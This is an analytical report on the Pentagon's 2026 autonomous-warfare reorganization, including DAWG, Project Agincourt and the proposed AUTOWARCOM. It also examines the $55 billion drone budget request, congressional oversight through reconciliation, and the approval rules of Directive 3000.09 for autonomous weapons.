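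The heads of the services and other Pentagon bodies must now also "coordinate" with the manager before discussing the design, testing, purchase or delivery of these drones with lawmakers. Military Times said they must clear their plans with the office, which is a little stronger than Hegseth's wording. Even under Hegseth's wording, a general with doubts about a drone would have to approach the office responsible for it before briefing a senator, which could easily discourage candor.

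The change took effect immediately for DAWG. Its director became part of the new manager's organization, and the manager took over direction of its missions and funding lines. Its staff stayed where they were. If Congress approved the $55 billion, the money would be budgeted under DAWG's name, but the manager would direct the spending. Hegseth did not name a manager in the memo.

### Project Agincourt and the October absorption

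Hegseth had been promising since April that the Pentagon would create a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, which is a headquarters beneath one of the combatant commands. Creating one is a sign to the military that a mission is permanent, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

His announcement was easy to confuse with another one. Donovan, by then a full general in charge of U.S. Southern Command, set up his own autonomous warfare command the same month (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). That command serves Latin America and the Caribbean, and its tasks include countering drug cartels.

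On 30 September Hegseth announced a larger organization, a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) for the whole military. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* that he wanted it to have "service-like authorities". A combatant command normally fights with forces that the Army, Navy and other services have trained and equipped. AUTOWARCOM would do some of the training and equipping itself, so that the people fighting with drones would have more control over what the Pentagon bought.

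A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Hegseth chose West, the director of DIU, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, to run the project. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* calls them chief executive and chief operating officer of DRPM-UxS, while Vincent gives them the same titles at the project. The difference probably matters little, because Hegseth assigned the project to the portfolio office and they appear to lead both.

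In an October letter to industry, West and Strasiser said competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military bought in quantity and which it dropped, according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. Combat performance comes too late to check whether an autonomous weapon chooses its targets properly, because Directive 3000.09 requires approval before fielding.

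On 14 October, Anderson told an Association of the United States Army conference that a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare within SOCOM was absorbing DAWG. Breaking Defense reported his remarks, and UA.News summarized them in *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. The task force would support Project Agincourt and help create AUTOWARCOM.

Penn described the move differently at the same conference, saying DAWG had gone into a Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare that reports directly to DRPM-UxS. He and Anderson were almost certainly talking about the same task force. Their accounts are consistent if SOCOM houses the staff and DRPM-UxS directs the work, which was already the arrangement under the June memo.

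The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the resulting division of labor in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). The portfolio office handles technology development and early testing. The task force handles operational testing, training and deployment, and the services do most of the buying.

*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component of the new command. The Army was the first to reorganize, on 1 October, when its acting secretary ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and a single acquisition official for autonomy. He also told the Army to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" and field them by fiscal 2028.

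On 30 November West and Strasiser sent senior officials a one-page memo with deadlines, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- By 4 December 2026, send guidance to the joint force and tell the services to create career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, consult Congress on the command's acquisition and service-like powers.
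- By 7 January 2027, nominate the first commander.
- By 1 October 2027, have the command ready to begin operating.

The memo also contains the command's approved mission, which is to build cheap unmanned systems at scale, adapt them and make the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission includes nothing about human control over the use of force.

### What the President can do without Congress

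The President can probably create the command alone. Vincent reported that a new combatant command requires authorization by statute, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that existing law lets the President establish one if he notifies Congress within 60 days. Trump did this with U.S. Space Command in 2019. The firm's reading is more convincing because it rests on section 161 of title 10 of the U.S. Code and a recent precedent.

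Congress can still delay the command. The Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the powers Hegseth wants may require a new law. He is modeling the command on SOCOM, which has its own budget and can buy equipment for its forces. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress did not act, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary". That would get a headquarters running, but he can delegate only powers he already has, and a later secretary could revoke the delegation. He also cannot appropriate money. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill whose passage is in doubt.

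The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar command in June, more than three months before Hegseth's speech. Section 917 of its 2027 NDAA would let the Pentagon establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (RASCOM), also under a four-star officer. RASCOM would have its own budget line, career fields and service components, and it could run operational tests. Its purchasing powers would be more limited than those Hegseth wants.

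Committee staff said Ukraine's separate drone service partly inspired the proposed command, RASCOM, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. They expected the command to later pass responsibility for preparing unmanned forces to the services. Wicker argued that RASCOM would standardize how the services use unmanned systems in combat. Kaine supported the proposal but stressed that it was "permissive, not mandatory". He voted against the full NDAA, which the committee approved 18–9.

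Several defense analysts objected to the new command in Common Dreams' opinionated piece *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities said it would duplicate work done elsewhere. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute noted that Hegseth had promised to cut the number of four-star officers by 20 percent, and expected the new headquarters to become a sales team for robots. The Pentagon had itself suggested reducing its combatant commands from 11 to 8.

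The Pentagon already had several overlapping drone offices, and a single command might replace some of them, which weakens the objection that it would duplicate existing work. Logan's worry that the command would act as a sales team is harder to answer, because it would be testing the same autonomous weapons it exists to spread.

The House had no matching provision. By early December the command looked unlikely to make it into the final NDAA, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, which reported a sign of trouble from Mike Rogers of Alabama, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Rogers had also said the full $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen".

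### Who was in charge in May and in December

At the time of the May hearing, Marks was the most recent publicly named director of DAWG. SOCOM supplied its forces, and department leaders, including Feinberg, set its direction. Hegseth had not yet given a single drone manager control of its programs and money.

In December the group's work belongs to the task force inside SOCOM. West and Strasiser direct the programs and the money through the portfolio office. That office formally answers to Feinberg, but the two men report directly to Hegseth on Project Agincourt. Operational commanders decide how to use the weapons, and the policy office still leads on Directive 3000.09. AUTOWARCOM, which is supposed to combine operations and buying, does not yet have a commander.

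## How the $55 billion request was built and what became of it

The Pentagon requested $54,599,650,000 for DAWG. The request is a single line in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the list of every research and development program the department wants Congress to fund. Only $1 billion was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion, about 98 percent of the request, was "mandatory" money, which here means it depended on a reconciliation bill that Congress had not yet produced.

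Published figures vary because Army Times (2026) rounded the total up to $55 billion, while Task & Purpose counted only the reconciliation money and reported "nearly $54 billion."

The $55 billion request, a single budget line, was larger than the entire research request of the Space Force ($40.7 billion) or the Navy ($36.2 billion), and nearly three times the Army's. It was about 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted for national defense. The reconciliation part was about 15 percent of the $350 billion the administration wanted by that route. Some reports mistook the 15 percent for a share of the whole defense budget, which overstates the request's share about fourfold.

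### What the money would buy

The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into five parts:

| Part | Billions | Share | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial signal | $16.85 | 31% | Unmanned systems for the air, land, sea surface and underwater |
| Counter-unmanned systems | $14.40 | 27% | Defending more than 250 sites against drones |
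| Contested logistics | $13.53 | 25% | Leased sites, containers and commercial transport to keep drones supplied under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.50 | 8% | Software and interfaces that let machines work together |
| Force generation | $4.32 | 8% | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |

Less than a third of the money would buy drones, and more than half would go to logistics and to defenses against other countries' drones. Drone purchases and collaborative autonomy software, the parts closest to Ernst's worry, total $21.35 billion, or about 40 percent of the request. Some of the machines this money would fund may carry no weapons. The request for autonomous weapons is therefore tens of billions of dollars less than $55 billion.

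Michael described DAWG as covering defenses against drones, which Marks had assigned to Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The budget request also supports Michael's description, with $14.4 billion for these defenses under DAWG and only $580 million on the task force's own research line.

The department groups all five parts under the name Drone Dominance, which is also the name of Metz's $1.1 billion program for small drones. The $53.6 billion does not cover every unmanned system in the request, although a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it was for "all unmanned efforts". The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) lists $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including the Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the MQ-25 refueling drone. This brings the full request for drones and counter-drone weapons to about $74 billion.

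All of DAWG's money is in a research account category meant for prototypes, although nearly a third is for purchases. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, a senior military budget official, defended the arrangement at an April briefing, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). He said that the military can buy equipment with research money but typically doesn't use it to buy a large lot of one thing, and that DAWG would keep changing what it bought. This makes sense for drones, since their designs go out of date quickly, but it fits less well with the overview's promise of "mass procurement".

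The budget tables partly support Ernst's view that oversight was not growing with the programs. The department wanted to cut the account for independent operational testing from $336 million to $112 million, including a cut to live-fire testing from $108 million to $11 million. Some of the work may have moved elsewhere, and a separate program that invests in testing capabilities would grow from $808 million to $1.15 billion, though better test equipment does not replace independent evaluators. The unclassified description of DAWG's $53.6 billion also names no funding for reviewing weapons under Directive 3000.09.

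### What the $225 million counts

DAWG's own budget line totaled $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. The 2027 request is about 242 times as large, an increase Breaking Defense put at 24,070 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison makes the jump look bigger than it was.

The $225.9 million baseline may be too low because DAWG received money from the 2025 reconciliation law. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript of the March hearing, Wicker mentioned the "significant funding" that Congress had provided for DAWG in reconciliation, and Marks said DAWG was using "critical reconciliation funding." If the $225.9 million was regular money, the baseline leaves out the reconciliation money and is too low. If it was the reconciliation money, the baseline may be complete, but then DAWG had no regular budget of its own in 2026.

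The department also planned to spend $1 billion from the 2025 law on common development of unmanned systems, under a separate budget line next to DAWG's. Including all of that money would raise the baseline to about $1.2 billion and reduce the increase to 45-fold, which shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Wicker said the 2025 law had set aside $2.5 billion for small drones in total. Adding that sum to DAWG's line instead would still leave a 20-fold increase.

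The 2027 figure also covers more activities than the 2026 one. The Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" oversight of unmanned programs, so part of the increase probably reflects work that other offices would have budgeted for. DAWG would also have up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion, while the 2026 figure is a single year's money.

Spread evenly over those five years, the reconciliation money would come to $10.7 billion a year. With the regular $1 billion, DAWG would have $11.7 billion in its first year, about 52 times the baseline. The first-year figure would probably be higher, since the official said buying, training and upkeep would be heaviest in the early years. The department could also spend the whole sum in two years.

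Ernst was right that the Pentagon wanted a huge expansion, and it remains huge after all of these corrections. But the well-known multiple is a poor measure of how many more weapons the military would field in a year.

### How reconciliation loosens Congress's control

Jules Hurst, who was performing the duties of Pentagon comptroller, explained at the April briefing why the department put high-priority programs in the reconciliation request. He said the department would have more flexibility over when to commit the money, and that it had chosen items that needed a one-time boost and technologies that were changing quickly, such as DAWG's and Golden Dome's.

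The flexibility is real, but DAWG is an odd candidate for one-time money because operators need paying every year and drones need replacing. The overview includes "personnel pipelines" and sustainment. Wicker told the March hearing that steady orders for small drones had to continue for "quite a few years". If the $53.6 billion were a single boost, the Pentagon would later have to cover those costs from its regular budget or shrink the force it had built.

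The administration also had a political reason for using reconciliation. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) argued that it would stop Democrats from holding defense increases "hostage" in exchange for more nondefense spending. The defense request assumed a reconciliation bill for the second year in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Avoiding that bargain would also have taken away Democrats' leverage over autonomous weapons. Those who wanted Congress to limit the weapons, such as Slotkin, could have asked for limits in return for their votes on a regular appropriations bill. Republicans would not have needed those votes to pass a reconciliation bill, and the Byrd rule would have made it hard to attach the limits anyway.

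Regular appropriations also tie the department's spending to a detailed list of budget items. For fiscal 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement set control at the most specific level of budget item, including each line of the R-1 as Congress amends it. The main exceptions are military personnel and operating accounts. If Congress funds DAWG this way, the department must follow its reprogramming rules to move the money elsewhere.

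A reconciliation bill binds the department only to the details Congress writes into it. Congress can be specific, as it was in 2025 when it reserved money for small drones, but the department's five-part plan for DAWG would not be binding by itself. If the law gave DAWG $53.6 billion without a breakdown, officials could move money from counter-drone defenses to attack drones without changing the budget line. The R-1's column headings for 2026 reflect this difference between regular and reconciliation money, with "enacted" for the first and "spend plan" for the second.

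The long spending period may matter more than the missing detail. When a program needs new money every year, its officials have to answer appropriators' questions each time, and appropriators can cut the program if the answers are bad. DAWG could have gone up to five years without needing most of its money renewed, which is a long time for weapons whose software may change every week. Lawmakers could still hold hearings and pass restrictions in the NDAA, but they would have lost their easiest way to make the Pentagon respond.

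### The case for the money and the doubts about spending it

The Pentagon mainly argued that wars had shown what cheap drones could do and that the United States did not have enough of them. Whitney told DefenseScoop (2026) that the military needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones "at cost and scale". Benjamin Jensen, a specialist on future war at CSIS, told Task & Purpose that $100,000 drones were destroying radars worth millions.

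West told senators in March that Hegseth saw "risk aversion" as the department's major risk. Without reconciliation funds, Michael said, "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

A large commitment could also help American drone makers lower their prices. Wicker said American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones, partly because subsidized Chinese companies had pushed American firms out of the world market. Companies won't build big factories for small, uncertain orders, and without big factories their prices stay high. The Pentagon official said DAWG would concentrate purchases in the early years and then scale back, keeping production lines open without buying too many drones.

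But it is hard to see how the industry could have absorbed so much so soon. Reed asked in March whether the department was building real industrial capacity or "creating demand that will outstrip supply". He also worried about motors and batteries, because China dominates the supply of both and the Pentagon wanted to remove Chinese parts.

Drone Dominance's first order was for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, or $150 million, with delivery over five months. DAWG wanted $16.85 billion for purchases, 112 times as much. That would buy more than 3 million drones at the same price, or about 480,000 at the price of a LUCAS. DAWG would have bought far fewer machines because its mix included expensive boats and submarines, but suppliers would still have had to expand extremely quickly.

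DAWG had little track record of its own. Its predecessor, Replicator, reportedly delivered only hundreds of drones. Replicator's fiscal 2025 request was $500 million, less than a hundredth of DAWG's request two years later. Defense One (2026) described the wider acquisition system as slow and broken, and DefenseScoop found officials "tight-lipped" about DAWG's progress. Some secrecy is reasonable for a weapons program, but it makes a $54.6 billion request hard to justify to Congress.

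Hurst nearly conceded the point when discussing the Office of Strategic Capital, which makes loans to manufacturers and was also part of the reconciliation request. He said the office might hold money over into later years if it lacked good opportunities, and that the department had designed the reconciliation request around programs that might need this flexibility. That is sensible budgeting, but it also implies that officials did not know how quickly they could use the money.

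The best evidence for the Pentagon's side is how fast it committed the 2025 reconciliation money. By the end of September 2026 it had obligated (legally committed, usually by signing contracts) $148.5 billion of $152.4 billion, or about 97 percent, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). That pace makes it likely that DAWG could have committed its money within five years. But the figure covers all kinds of defense spending, and a signed contract does not guarantee that drones will be delivered or will work.

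### What Congress had done by December 2026

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 defense bill on 24 June by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill includes $1 billion for DAWG, which is all the regular money the Pentagon had requested for it, and $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, according to the committee's summary. In its report, the committee called the administration's division of defense money between regular appropriations and reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". As of mid-November, the full House had not voted on the bill and Senate appropriators had not marked up their own version, Greenberg Traurig reported.

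The 2027 NDAA had gone further. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate version stalled after an attempt to open debate failed. Both would authorize about $1.14 trillion in regular defense spending, matching the total request. But an authorization could not make up for the missing reconciliation package.

The House budget resolution, which passed in July by two votes, allows the House Armed Services Committee to add no more than $60 billion to deficits over ten years through reconciliation, far less than the $350 billion requested. The Senate Budget Committee chose the same limit in August, but the full Senate had not adopted a resolution by mid-November, so no reconciliation bill could advance.

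DAWG's request alone would take up 89 percent of that $60 billion, leaving little for munitions, Golden Dome or anything else. If Congress instead cut every program in proportion, DAWG would get about $9.2 billion, or $10.2 billion with the regular $1 billion. That total is 45 times its 2026 budget line, so even a much smaller reconciliation bill could pay for a very fast expansion if Congress passed one.

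Without a bill, DAWG would get only the regular $1 billion, assuming the House figure survives. That would still be 4.4 times its 2026 budget line. Ernst's concern about the pace of AI targeting doesn't depend on the budget, but her argument based on the size of the increase would be much weaker.

The Pentagon has not received even the $1 billion. Since 1 October it has operated under a continuing resolution that lasts until 11 December and, as usual, bars new programs and higher production rates. Defense Daily reported that the White House has asked Congress for exceptions in the next stopgap bill, including for munitions and Golden Dome. Little money remains from the 2025 law, because the department has committed nearly all of it and reserved some of the rest for other offices.

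Michael warned of "tradeoffs," but he suggested that the department might favor cheaper autonomous weapons over more "exquisite" platforms, so DAWG could end up with a larger share of a smaller budget. The administration might also seek some of the money in a supplemental bill for the war with Iran. Officials have said that such a request could include weapons from the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Neither option looks likely to produce close to $53.6 billion.

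On 14 October Hegseth said he would keep pushing for at least $350 billion "regardless of what happens in the midterms". Democrats then won both chambers, so Republicans had only until 3 January to pass a reconciliation bill without Democratic votes. Around the start of December, Trump insisted that his $1.5 trillion request "cannot be cut", but Defense Daily reported that reconciliation appeared to have hit a dead end.

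Congress has therefore provided none of the $54.6 billion so far. If it does not finish the 2027 appropriations before the new Congress meets, the administration will have to negotiate with committees led by Democrats. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants a national security approach that does not need a defense budget above $1 trillion. The administration's regular request already exceeds $1 trillion without any reconciliation money for DAWG.

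## How Directive 3000.09 controls autonomous weapons

Ernst and Michael agreed at the hearing that Directive 3000.09 needed updating. The current version, issued in 2023, sets design and testing requirements for every weapon it covers and requires senior officials' approval for some autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office at the time of its release, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

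### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." Selecting a target means identifying what to attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, this definition arguably covers older weapons such as Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s.

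An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also picks its own targets and fires if the operator does nothing, but the operator can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software can still handle tasks such as finding possible targets, showing them to the operator, timing the shot and steering the weapon in. The category also covers "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. Crews must fire these in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on.

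The 2012 version of the directive did not explain the term "specific target group." The 2023 version gives examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and rules out general classes, such as one model of tank. An officer who sends drones at six tanks beside a bridge has therefore selected the targets, while one who sends them after any tank of that model in the valley has left the selection to the drones. Scharre (2023), writing in *NOTEWORTHY*, calls this the most significant clarification in the new text. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive.

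A weapon's category also depends on how the military means to use it. Anduril's Altius drones can apparently carry out a whole mission by themselves, but according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each strike. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous, though it could be autonomous under different orders, and the only difference may be a procedure or a software setting.

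The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand. Its examples are laser- and wire-guided munitions, but the exclusion probably also covers an ordinary first-person-view drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. According to the Congressional Research Service, someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A commander who knows what a weapon attacks, where it will go and who else is there might meet the standard without seeing the target.

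The directive is less strict than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, and the revised directive does not contain it either. Officials use it anyway. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. That may accurately describe current practice, but the department could change the practice without changing the directive.

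In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, the United States argued for a flexible standard because the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. The paper's main examples were the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defensive systems, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. Requiring a person to approve every shot could leave a ship defenseless against a large attack.

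The paper also distinguished judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button whenever the computer recommends a strike has control over the weapon but exercises little judgment. Automation can sometimes improve judgment by taking over basic tasks and giving the operator time to understand the wider situation.

People can also decide in advance what a weapon can attack. The paper described a weapon that can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery can target an area of land. Another might attack only things that emit a signal specific to military equipment, such as an enemy radar. Neither weapon has to apply the law of war, because a person has already decided that everything it can attack is a lawful target.

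The button example shows that human approval does not guarantee good judgment, but approval may still be necessary. A rule could require that a person approve each strike and have enough time and information to do so properly. The government rejected a fixed rule partly because it thought technology would soon make one obsolete. The resulting standard is flexible but has no minimum, so it is hard to name a weapon that would clearly fail it.

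### Testing and limits on an attack

Much of the directive's practical effect comes from its more specific rules on testing, training and design, which apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however the military buys them. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. After initial operational testing, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also confirm that they can quickly reprogram any AI in the weapon using new data.

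The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The directive sets no numerical error rate, but has the research office oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

A weapon must also finish its attack within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. The United States gave the example of a ceasefire that begins after a commander has authorized an attack. Even a strike on the authorized target could then be unintended.

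Scharre correctly concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, but the directive sets no maximum duration or area. The same rule would apply whether a commander intended a weapon to search a city block for ten minutes or a province for a week.

Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for operators to turn a weapon's functions on and off. It also incorporates the Pentagon's AI principles, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. But only an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let a person stop an attack in progress. The directive does not expressly require other autonomous weapons to keep a radio link, so a drone that loses contact may have to detect on its own that it has exceeded its limits.

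### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials unless it falls under an exemption. The directive's one-page flowchart turns the exemptions into four questions:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or is it only for semi-autonomous use?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that targets equipment and defends people's bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or overwhelming in number?
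3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that targets equipment and defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some electronic jamming does?

If the answer to any of the four questions is "yes", the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process without senior review. If all four answers are "no", it needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding.

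None of the exemptions from senior review covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets for lethal force. A new weapon designed to do that needs senior review unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review. Semi-autonomous weapons can attack people without senior review as long as an operator selects the targets.

The third exemption, for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles, is the loosest. Scharre points out that it isn't limited to fast or massed attacks, as the exemption for missile defenses on crewed ships is. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous gun for self-defense. If it wandered near crewed enemy tanks, it could fight them even though no senior official had approved the gun.

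His example stretches the exemption, which requires an operator who can intervene and a robot that actually needs defending. But the directive does not specify how close or immediate a threat must be, and almost any drone in enemy territory is under threat. The exemption could become important if DAWG buys large numbers of armed drones and boats.

The organization developing a weapon first decides whether the weapon needs review. Pentagon acquisition guidance must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. Scharre writes that under the 2012 version, the acquisition process had no box to check. The new requirement makes the question harder to overlook, but it does not require an independent official to answer it.

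Developers who are unsure whether a weapon needs review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which is separate from DAWG despite the similar name. The working group includes representatives from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, testing and AI offices, along with Pentagon lawyers and the Joint Staff. It can also help prepare a weapon for review, but it cannot approve or reject anything. Horowitz described it as a "clearing house" for people with questions, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

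### What officials check before signing

Three officials must approve the weapon at each stage, so any one of them can stop it:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
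| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The weapon, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Limits and bystanders | The design keeps attacks within set limits, and the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess performance and show that engineers can correct bad behavior quickly |
| Safety | The design minimizes failures | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
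| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of three officials who must sign off before development. The under secretary for policy, whose office sent nobody to the hearing, must sign off before development and again before fielding.

The second checklist does not repeat the specific check on risks to non-targets. The general rules still require testing to provide confidence that attacks stay within their limits, and lawyers must still review the weapon. The omission is still odd, because officials would know much more about the danger to bystanders after testing than before development.

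The review starts fairly late, as a weapon approaches formal development. For major programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product for the military. For smaller programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that earlier laboratory work and field experiments do not need senior approval.

"Fielding" is a broader term that covers making a weapon available for operational use under any acquisition method, including prototyping. DAWG requested all its money under an account category meant for prototypes. Calling a drone a prototype would let engineers experiment with it, but would not let commanders use an unapproved autonomous weapon in a war.

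### Changed weapons and waivers

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. A swarm approved for attacking ships at sea would almost certainly need a new review before searching for trucks in a city.

Software updates are harder to judge because they need new signatures only if they make the weapon "substantially" different, a term the directive does not define. Engineers who retrain a drone's targeting model every week would have to test each change but might not need new signatures. Fifty small updates could add up to a very different weapon, and the directive does not specify when to count them together.

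Commanders also need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. If a drone entered service as a semi-autonomous weapon, a commander could not turn on a mode that lets it choose targets without that approval.

The three under secretaries involved in the reviews and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs can each ask the Deputy Secretary to waive senior review for "urgent military need." The directive does not define urgent need or put a time limit on the waiver.

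As Deputy Secretary, Feinberg decides whether to grant a waiver, and he also oversees the portfolio office under pressure to deliver most of the drones. Even if he doesn't misuse the power, the waiver is a weaker safeguard than it would be if someone without a stake in the delivery schedule made the decision.

### Three weapons on the flowchart

In automatic mode, a destroyer's missile defenses are an operator-supervised autonomous weapon because the computer chooses incoming missiles and fires at them while the crew watches. Assuming there is no earlier approval, the answer to the first question is "no", because the weapon has a mode that is more than semi-autonomous. The answer to the second is "yes", because it targets equipment and defends a ship with people aboard against fast or massed attacks, so it doesn't need senior review.

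These exempt weapons can still be dangerous. Patriot batteries have accidentally shot down friendly aircraft, and the United States acknowledged in its 2018 paper that operator error often contributes to such failures. The exemption makes sense because a crew may have only seconds to respond, but the directive's testing and training rules still have to prevent these accidents.

A one-way attack drone such as LUCAS is semi-autonomous if a person chooses its target, for example by entering the location of a particular radar station before launch. The answer to the first question is then "yes", and the drone does not need senior review. Adding a camera that recognizes the radar and guides the drone through its final dive would not change the result.

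The developer would, however, need senior approval if the drone had a mode for finding another radar when the first was missing, even if the military expected to use that mode only occasionally. In that mode, the drone could select a target that nobody had chosen, and the exemptions for defensive and non-lethal weapons would not apply.

Suppose a commander launches 40 drones with orders to destroy any armored vehicles they find in a 10-kilometer square over the next half hour. "Armored vehicles" is a general class, so the drones select the targets. Unless an earlier approval covers the drones, they need senior review because they are autonomous, they are attacking instead of defending, and they carry explosives.

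The swarm would still need approval even if an operator watched it and could call it off, because operator supervision exempts only certain defensive weapons. The developer would have to show that the drones stay inside the square and stop on time, and that their design and planned use account for the risk to an ambulance or a bus. If the required officials approved the swarm at both stages, the directive would allow the military to field it.

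Just Security describes a harder case in which aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of tanks and a brigade launches a drone swarm 20 minutes later to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The attack looks semi-autonomous because the commander selected a specific group at launch, but the drones must now search for individual tanks that may or may not have belonged to that group.

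The directive does not settle this case. The more sensible reading is that drones are selecting new targets if they cannot tell the original tanks from others, and that a swarm designed to search this way needs senior review. The developer would have to resolve the question before fielding the swarm, because a commander could not get two rounds of approval during an attack.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

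The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 in 2023, but its definition of an autonomous weapon and its human judgment standard stayed essentially the same. A 2017 amendment had only updated titles and references (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2012). Horowitz called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said the department was due to renew the policy after ten years. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own news article, also cited changes in technology and the security environment as reasons for the update.

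Some of the additions made the rules stricter. The original required weapons to finish attacks within an intended time, and the revision added an intended area. It also directed officials to consider risks to non-targets before development, specified which changes require a new review, and applied the Pentagon's AI principles to weapons. The new definition of a target group made it harder to pass off a drone that hunts for a type of vehicle as semi-autonomous.

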